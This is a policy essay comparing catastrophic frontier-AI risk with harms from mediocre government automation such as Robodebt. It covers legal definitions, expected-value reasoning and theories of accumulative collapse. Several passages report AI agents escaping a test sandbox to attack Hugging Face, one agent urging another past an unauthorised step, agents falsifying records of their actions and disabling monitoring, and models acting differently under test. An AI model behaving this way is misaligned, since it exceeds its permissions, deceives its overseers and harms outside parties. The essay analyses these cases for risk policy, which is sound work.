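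The two dangers differ most in severity. A single event involving a frontier model could kill millions of people, while a false welfare debt costs one household a limited amount. Robodebt's false debts averaged about A$4,100, though some cases ended in deaths. The total harm from a welfare system therefore grows roughly in line with the number of people it assesses wrongly, unless many such harms can together bring down institutions, as the hypothesis of accumulative risk holds.

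The two kinds of risk differ much less in how correlated the failures are. Robodebt used one rule to raise debts against about 433,000 people. Copies of one AI model tend to respond alike to the same situation, and the agents in the July incident also influenced each other. In OpenAI's account, one agent paused over whether its next step would be unauthorised, and within six minutes another told it to go ahead. Correlated welfare errors still reach people as separate losses, so a court can stop the scheme partway through, whereas an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents may be over before anyone understands it.

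A pandemic or a power failure would be obvious to everyone, whereas a housing applicant may never learn that an AI system's score moved them down the list. But the warning signs of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model are also easy to miss. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records examined. AAP notes that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. In both fields, the organisation with the most to lose from disclosure usually holds the evidence.

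Whether harm can be reversed depends on what was lost. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, and Australia could refund debts, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads or a model's files once thieves have copied them. Administrative systems can also do permanent harm, since nobody can give Angela Lipps back her five months in jail. But only frontier models could do permanent harm to a whole society, which would leave nobody in a position to compensate the victims.

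Welfare errors mostly harm people with little money or political influence. Ministers, journalists and AI researchers are seldom wrongly told to repay benefits, but they would be at risk in a pandemic created with AI. This may partly explain why frontier risk gets so much of their attention, though it doesn't show whether they are right to worry.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets three further conditions:

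1. The harm must arise from a single incident.
2. The model must have used more than 10^26 calculations in training.
3. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Robodebt would not qualify even if it had happened in the same country, because software that divides annual income by 26 is not a frontier model. It might not meet the other criteria either. Its unlawful debts came to A$1.76 billion, or roughly US$1.2 billion, which is over the property threshold, but the money it collected, a little over US$500 million, is not. Nobody has published a count of related deaths and serious injuries, so it is uncertain whether Robodebt would meet the other threshold. A lawyer would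 also have to argue that four years of separate debts were one incident.

The same scheme would probably still fall outside the definition if a government ran it with a frontier model, because officials chose the averaging rule and kept the program running under their supervision. The closest item on the list is theft by false pretence, which counts only if the model acts without meaningful oversight.

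The EU defines harm more broadly. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole that can spread at scale, with no minimum number of deaths. A scheme that wrongly billed 433,000 people could well meet that part of the definition. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under *Article 51*, the authorities presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training a fraud score on a few thousand old files might take a trillion (10^12), one ten-trillionth of that threshold.

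The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives harmful discrimination at scale as an example of systemic risk, and says that some less advanced models may pose such risks through their reach. This still applies only to general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's voluntary code of practice always requires developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

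These laws use computing power as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before release and it roughly indicates what a model can do. But it doesn't indicate how much harm a weak program will do, which depends on how much authority an agency gives the program and how many people it checks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related point when he vetoed an earlier bill, saying that rules for only the largest models could create "a false sense of security". He later signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models.

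Lawmakers did this to avoid burdening smaller companies. A capability threshold is reasonable for biological weapons, where a weak model can't help much, but rules for welfare software need to depend on what officials use it for. The EU AI Act takes this approach in its rules for high-risk uses, which cover benefits and policing however simple the AI is. The Act also counts a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights as a "serious incident", so Robodebt's results might qualify if a learned model produced them, but not if the original arithmetic did. However, the rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, while those for high-risk uses won't apply until December 2027.

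SB 53 also did not cover a frontier incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack, because nobody died or was injured and the models were undergoing a safety test. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. San Francisco Public Press reported at the time that New York's bill also covered incidents that showed an increased risk.

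California's attorney general sued under much more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Robodebt also ended under a general law, when the government conceded in court that it had no legal basis for Amato's debt.

### The expected-value argument

The most common argument for putting frontier models first multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people:

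8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000 expected deaths

To compare this with Robodebt, suppose that one death counts the same as A$5 million, which is close to the value Australian officials use in cost-benefit analysis. The A$1.76 billion in false debts would then equal about 350 deaths, and the extinction risk would be as bad as 230 Robodebts. This conversion is crude because it treats every cancelled debt as a loss and leaves out distress and suicide. But even if Robodebt's true harm were ten times greater, the extinction risk would equal 23 Robodebts.

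Critics reply that nobody has measured the 1 in 100,000 figure. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion between the groups barely narrowed the gap. Those probabilities imply 240 million and 30 million expected deaths.

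A second problem is that the size of the harm can outweigh everything else in the calculation. On the figures above, a chance of extinction of about 1 in 23 million would be as bad as Robodebt. A chance of 1 in 10 million would mean 800 expected deaths, more than twice Robodebt's 350, while 1 in a billion would mean only eight. No evidence could distinguish between those two probabilities, yet the choice between them determines whether extinction ranks above or below Robodebt. By the same arithmetic, even a new tax form would carry 8,000 expected deaths if a minister were persuaded that it had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction.

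People who worry about extinction can fairly answer that AI, unlike the tax form, could plausibly kill people in several ways. Agents carried out part of one in the July incident. Ignoring a risk because nobody has measured it also means guessing, in this case that the probability is zero. Both groups in the tournament gave estimates hundreds of times higher than 1 in 100,000, so the argument doesn't depend on a tiny probability.

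Experience with nuclear power suggests that AI researchers could base risk estimates on measurements instead of guesses. In 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, American engineers estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown by combining failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves. A later review found that they had understated their uncertainty, but their estimate did start from measurements. AI researchers could similarly measure how often agents leave a test environment and how often monitors catch them. This would require complete incident records, which outsiders don't have when a company discloses only 27 of 80 incidents.

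Documented harm is also easier to prove than expected harm. A court can establish who received a false debt, which rule produced it and how much the state must repay, but no one can claim compensation for a death that is only expected. The state would owe a woman the A$5,850 it wrongly collected from her even if spending the money on AI safety would save more lives. A counterargument is that this explains why governments must compensate known victims, but not why they should neglect people who could die later and would then be just as real.

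The total of 80,000 is also the wrong number for deciding what to do, because a government can only reduce the risk, not eliminate it. A programme that cut the 1 in 100,000 chance by 1% would save 800 expected lives, while a cut of a millionth would save 0.08. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the effect of a typical safety programme. By contrast, following the 2014 legal advice on income averaging would have cost almost nothing and prevented all the unlawful debts. Even someone who accepts the expected-value argument should want governments to take opportunities like that.

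### Does one danger distract from the other?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society as electricity did, powerfully but over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning people don't yet know whether its probability is above zero. They think estimates of extinction risk are too poorly grounded to guide policy, and prefer measures that limit damage whatever its cause.

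The July incident supports their recommendation to build resilience. Hugging Face, an outside company that had no warning, detected the attack and stopped it days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. But their main argument is that adoption is slow, and slow adoption gives little protection against a model that causes harm inside the developer's laboratory before any customer has adopted it.

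Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an illusion that distracts from governing digital technology. AGI usually means a machine that can do almost any mental task a human can. Mueller argues that no machine intelligence is truly general, that people wrongly imagine machines having aims of their own, and that even superior intelligence would not bring unlimited power. He prefers rules for particular uses of the technology.

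That would suit welfare software very well. But frontier models are dangerous even if his case against AGI is right, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed neither general intelligence nor aims of their own. People had given them the goal of achieving a test score, and they pursued it by means nobody had approved.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and warns that focusing on it could divert regulators and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and other present harms. By contrast, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who prioritize catastrophic risks usually argue that a society can learn from a failure like Robodebt but cannot recover from extinction.

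In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then rated how much various AI risks worried them.

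The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. In a news release from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument. It doesn't show what happens after years of coverage, and it doesn't measure effects on money or officials' time, which are more limited than concern. A minister can worry about both dangers but may have room for only one AI bill in a parliamentary session.

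The history of the EU's AI Act gives mixed evidence on whether concern about frontier models distracts lawmakers from the risks of AI in state administration. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, already covered high-risk uses such as welfare decisions. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and still legislated on the high-risk uses. Yet the general-purpose rules took effect first, and lawmakers postponed the high-risk ones. Their stated reason was that technical standards were late, which would have been a problem even without concern about extinction.

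### Would better models reduce everyday errors?

Another argument for concentrating on frontier models, that mediocre systems will stop being a problem as software improves, is partly true. Better models make fewer errors of prediction, in which the software misjudges something that the evidence could have shown. Newer face-matching algorithms confuse strangers less often, and AAP notes that language models now make up facts less often. But no model can correct for missing evidence, as when a record doesn't show when a person earned their wages.

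In an error of rule, the software correctly applies a wrong instruction. A more accurate program would have calculated the same averages for Robodebt. A strong language model could have identified the conflict between averaging and the law, but lawyers had already warned of it and officials left their warning out of the Cabinet proposal.

A better model can even worsen errors caused by incentives. If a food-aid office saves money by turning away families whose circumstances are hard to prove, a more capable model can find those families faster. It could just as easily find eligible people who have never applied, if officials asked it to.

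People's chances of getting a wrong decision corrected depend more on notices, evidence and tribunals than on the quality of the original prediction. Claimants could use a language model to understand a notice and write an appeal, which would help those who now give up. But more appeals would lengthen the queue, unless the tribunal worked faster or the agency itself corrected the fault that the cases share.

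Suppose an agency makes 10,000 wrong findings a year, 6,000 through bad predictions and 4,000 through a bad rule, and later corrects 5% of them. A new model that removes nine-tenths of the prediction errors leaves 4,600 wrong findings, of which 4,370 are never corrected. Keeping the old model but correcting 60% of the wrong findings would leave 4,000 uncorrected. If the new model costs so little to run that the agency triples its checks, it makes 13,800 wrong findings a year, up from the original 10,000.

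An agency that buys a stronger model may also take on some of the risks of frontier models. California's complaint, as Boone reports, cites OpenAI's findings that AI agents inside the company had disabled monitoring and that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A benefits office is far less able to supervise such a model than OpenAI is. Random rechecks against payslips and employers' records would still work, since they don't rely on the model's account of its reasoning.

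## Whether ordinary failures can add up to a catastrophe

An expected-value calculation counts each false debt or wrongful arrest as a separate loss and adds them up. The total would be too low if the losses also damaged the institutions that a society relies on in a crisis. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a decline from which humanity can never recover) through this kind of damage.

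Most writing on the subject assumes what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control, ends or permanently cripples civilisation. Under what she calls accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until a trigger it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up.

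### From small disturbances to collapse

Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A collapse would go through four steps:

1. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. It spreads to other systems that depend on the first.
3. It grows, because each system builds on the last one's error or because the effects feed back to where they began.
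4. Past some threshold, one more small disturbance changes the whole system abruptly, like glass shattering under rising pressure.

Her illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Faults in medical and communications software get worse under the strain, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

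Automated administration plays a small part in this scenario, mainly through discriminatory profiling. The pathogens and the attack on the power grids are dangers people usually attribute to frontier models. At most, the scenario shows how mediocre systems could make a society more vulnerable to such dangers.

The argument needs three premises: the harms make one another worse, society's resilience does not recover between them, and there is a threshold beyond which collapse is permanent. A toy model with invented numbers shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose an institution starts with 100 points of capacity, new failures remove 5 points a year, and repairs restore a quarter of whatever was already missing. The shortfall stops growing when repairs match losses:

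lasting shortfall = yearly loss ÷ share repaired each year = 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 points

If collapse begins at a shortfall of 50 points, this institution is safe however long the failures continue. If repairs restore only a twentieth of the gap each year, the shortfall rises towards 100 and passes 50 in the 14th year. If the harms interact and triple the yearly loss from 5 points to 15, the shortfall rises towards 60, which is also above the threshold. Nobody has measured the real values, and Kasirzadeh leaves the threshold to later research.

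The claim that a collapse would be permanent is the hardest to support. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but societies also recovered from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that it could cause a permanent collapse, and that a civilisation could recover without restoring today's institutions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

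### The polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more concrete account of the first premise. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales, an Oxford philosopher, suggests that some AI harms would reduce society's ability to deal with the others, in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
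- Dealing with one harm could use up the staff and money needed for the next, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and so have little reason to fix it.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

From there he describes three routes to an existential catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control, societies could hand most decisions to AI systems that serve human interests badly, or a weakened society could fail to stop AI systems from seizing power.

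Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. He compares his approach to NASA examining how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. He sets aside AI's benefits and the interactions that would reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident that leads to stricter rules, so his argument doesn't establish how likely a polycrisis is. He also assumes that AI agents won't pursue harmless goals by radically unexpected means, which looks doubtful after the attack on Hugging Face.

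### Slopworld

Both accounts still rely on very capable AI at some point, but *Slopworld 2035: the dangers of mediocre AI*, a 2025 story and essay by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes a catastrophe without it. In the story, a company dismisses nearly all its architects and sells buildings that customers design by talking to a chatbot. The buildings are bad but so cheap that developers make more money, while tenants have to live with mould. Other industries do the same, and politicians who own shares in AI companies allow it. Eventually too few experts remain to correct the mistakes. Planes crash, blackouts spread, and an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

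The essay gives three reasons to take this scenario seriously. It requires much less capable AI than other disaster scenarios, because the software only has to fool people. It could happen whether or not AI systems are aligned, meaning that their aims match what people want, because a well-meaning system can still do a job badly. And the danger can persist as models improve if people's trust in the models grows faster than the models' ability.

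titotal thinks the scenario very unlikely, mainly because the public would turn against the companies and demand regulation long before the end. The essay also expected progress to be slow outside a few fields, and pointed to language models' poor results in olympiad mathematics. Events have overtaken that expectation, and models are now far better at mathematics, programming and hacking. The third reason survives, because a better model can still receive more trust than it deserves. In government, officials may even rely on a model without trusting it, if staff cuts leave nobody to check its output.

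### What happened to trust

If ordinary failures weaken a state, the Dutch and Australian scandals should have had a measurable effect on trust, voting or benefit claims. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that "a government that does not see people loses trust" (quoted in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The national figures in the table, from Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*, are less clear.

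| Dutch people who trust | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | 40.0% | 53.2% | 30.4% | 24.6% |
| Politicians | 30.0% | 39.7% | 23.8% | 21.2% |
| Civil servants | 46.3% | 49.7% | 42.5% | 47.1% |

Trust in parliament fell by more than half after 2020, but it had peaked that year, at the start of the pandemic. *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic* found that 69% of the population trusted the government then and that this trust later declined strongly.

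The timing also makes the scandal a poor explanation for the fall in trust. On 14 January 2021, the day before the cabinet resigned, a poll by Kester (2021), in *Onderzoek*, found that 51% of respondents still had much or fair trust in the cabinet, and only a minority held it chiefly responsible. The prime minister's party won the election two months later. I&O Research (2021) found that the share of voters who trusted ministers fell from 49% at the beginning of March to 32% by September, after months of failed attempts to form a new cabinet. *Confidence in Dutch parliament fell sharply during second Covid year* (NL Times, 2022) reported that the Dutch government's social research office blamed both those attempts and the political aftermath of the scandal. The scandal probably contributed, but nobody has isolated its effect.

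Trust in civil servants fell by about four points between 2019 and 2022 and had fully recovered by 2025, although they ran the benefits office and might have been expected to lose the most trust from the scandal. This recovery counts against the premise that resilience does not return. In late 2022, only a quarter of the population trusted parliament, but almost 80% trusted the judiciary, the police and health care, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*.

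National averages are too coarse to show whether the affected parents lost trust in the state. The 43,753 parents whom the compensation scheme has recognised make up about 0.3% of Dutch people aged 15 and over. If all of them had lost all trust in the state, the national figure would have moved by a third of a percentage point at most. *Motie van de leden Azarkan en Van Raan* (2021), a motion by two MPs, proposed surveying the affected parents every quarter, which would have been a much better test.

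*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the same difficulty with chatbots. An average can hide a harmed group, and a change that follows the use of AI may have another cause. The paper adds that the difficulty of measuring a harm is not evidence of its absence.

There is less evidence from Australia. Braithwaite, in *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt*, argues that the scheme damaged democratic government and that people whom the state has harmed may stop cooperating with it, for example by working for undeclared cash. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt* argues that trust in government and in automation suffered most among people who depend on welfare. Both claims are plausible, but testing them would take surveys from before and after the scheme. The OECD's *Trust levels and drivers of trust in Australian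 public institutions* compares 2021 with 2023, both after Robodebt ended in 2019. Election results don't settle the matter either, because the governing coalition won in May 2019, while the department was still sending out debts, and lost in 2022, when voters had many other concerns.

### What happened to benefit claims

A motion in the Tweede Kamer suggested that falling trust and fear of repayment demands might have put people off claiming benefits. Wijzer in geldzaken's *Geldgesprekken met mensen met geldzorgen* (2022), based on interviews with people who had money worries, also found that fear was one of the main reasons for not applying.

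The statistics show no general decline in claiming benefits. *Onbenut recht* (Verberk, Hofland and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch government's economic research bureau, estimates the share of entitled people who did not claim three benefits. Between 2018 and 2021, that share rose from 10% to 12% for housing benefit and from almost 11% to just over 12% for health benefit. Fear among parents should have shown up in the figures for the child budget, a payment to lower-income families, but there the share fell from almost 15% in 2016 to 8.5% in 2021.

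Other changes make the figures harder to interpret. In 2020 the government extended housing benefit to people with higher incomes, who qualify for smaller sums and are less likely to claim them. A repair operation that began in 2018 paid parents who had wrongly missed out on the child budget, which may have hidden some of the effect of fear. Verberk and colleagues did not study people's reasons for not claiming, and they left out childcare benefit itself.

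The strongest evidence of lasting damage comes from Indiana, which hired IBM in the late 2000s to automate much of its welfare casework. IBM processed applications remotely for two-thirds of the state's counties, so Wu and Meyer could compare counties with and without the new system. Using records of nearly three million recipients, they found that after one year enrolment had fallen by 15% in food aid, 24% in cash aid for poor families and 4% in Medicaid (*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, 2023). Among people already on the programmes, needier people were more likely to drop out. Much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the state dropped the system.

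The Indiana study therefore supports the premise that some damage outlasts its cause. It measured how extra paperwork affected enrolment, but it did not show that the people who left stopped trusting the state, or that the state became less able to cope with other problems.

### Correction, and what it costs

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) contains the most direct criticism of Kasirzadeh. Jedlička argues that in her scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, from the Luddites who broke power looms to the screenwriters who went on strike over AI. He slightly overstates the criticism, since her diagram allows for partial recoveries. Even so, he expects the conflict over AI to be a major disruption in itself.

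Both scandals fit his criticism. Recipients sued, journalists and inquiries exposed the facts, and the governments stopped the practices and paid. Public attitudes may have shifted too. An analysis of 42 news articles, described in Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'*, found that the Australian press mostly portrayed Robodebt recipients as cheats in 2016 and as victims in 2023. After the Dutch cabinet fell, parliament examined three decades of anti-fraud policy, according to Dutch News' *Wide-ranging inquiry into discredited anti-fraud strategy begins* (2023).

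But correction was slow, and some of the harm could not be undone. Dutch News reported that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children from families caught up in the Dutch scandal. Repairing the damage also took a great deal of state capacity, much as Bales describes, and the Dutch recovery office has too few staff to meet its deadlines. If the disputed claim in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) is correct, the compensation scheme spent at least €600 million on people who were not victims, at €30,000 each.

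The strain stayed mostly within one policy area. Dutch hospitals, courts and tax collection kept working, so the case shows that harm can use up capacity but gives no sign that a threshold was near. Correlated errors could spread such a strain if several agencies had to repair the same fault at once, which has not happened in either country.

### The danger of adopting too little

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) warns of nearly the opposite problem: the US government is falling so far behind companies in using AI that it may be unable to respond to the dangers of advanced models. At the time, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. A government without AI tools might fail to test a dangerous model, detect an AI-assisted cyberattack or supervise companies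 whose technology it doesn't understand.

Forethought also argues that delay makes a later rush more likely. After a crisis, agencies would adopt powerful systems quickly, with less testing and less expertise of their own. But Forethought warns that hasty adoption today carries similar dangers, including unsafe systems and dependence on suppliers.

US agencies have reported many more uses of AI since then, but that doesn't show that the gap has closed. A government can have thousands of chatbots and fraud-scoring systems and still lack a team that can examine a frontier model. It can also automate too much in its benefits offices while automating too little in cybersecurity.

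Adopting bad systems can also make it harder to adopt good ones. The compensation for Robodebt alone could have paid for a lot of technical expertise. After such a failure, both officials and the public have reason to resist the next system, even a sound one. When Michigan laid off fraud investigators, it also lost people who could have judged whether a replacement for MiDAS worked.

If a frontier model helped someone release a pathogen, or a group of AI agents disabled a payment network, the government would need accurate records to reach people and send them money quickly. Michigan and Australia both sent important notices to old addresses. During the pandemic, US unemployment programmes paid people very quickly but lost a great deal of money to fraud.

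A government would also need people to believe its instructions, and families it had falsely accused might not. Officials would need enough expertise to question an AI company's account of what its model had done. If OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public, as California alleges, a government that relied on such a company for information could badly misjudge the danger.

Forethought recommends emergency teams of outside experts whom agencies could call in at short notice, and backup systems with qualified staff ready to take over. Trained staff would also be useful in failures much smaller than a catastrophe. Michigan needed them when it re-examined its fraud findings, and any government would need them if it had to switch off a model that its offices used every day.
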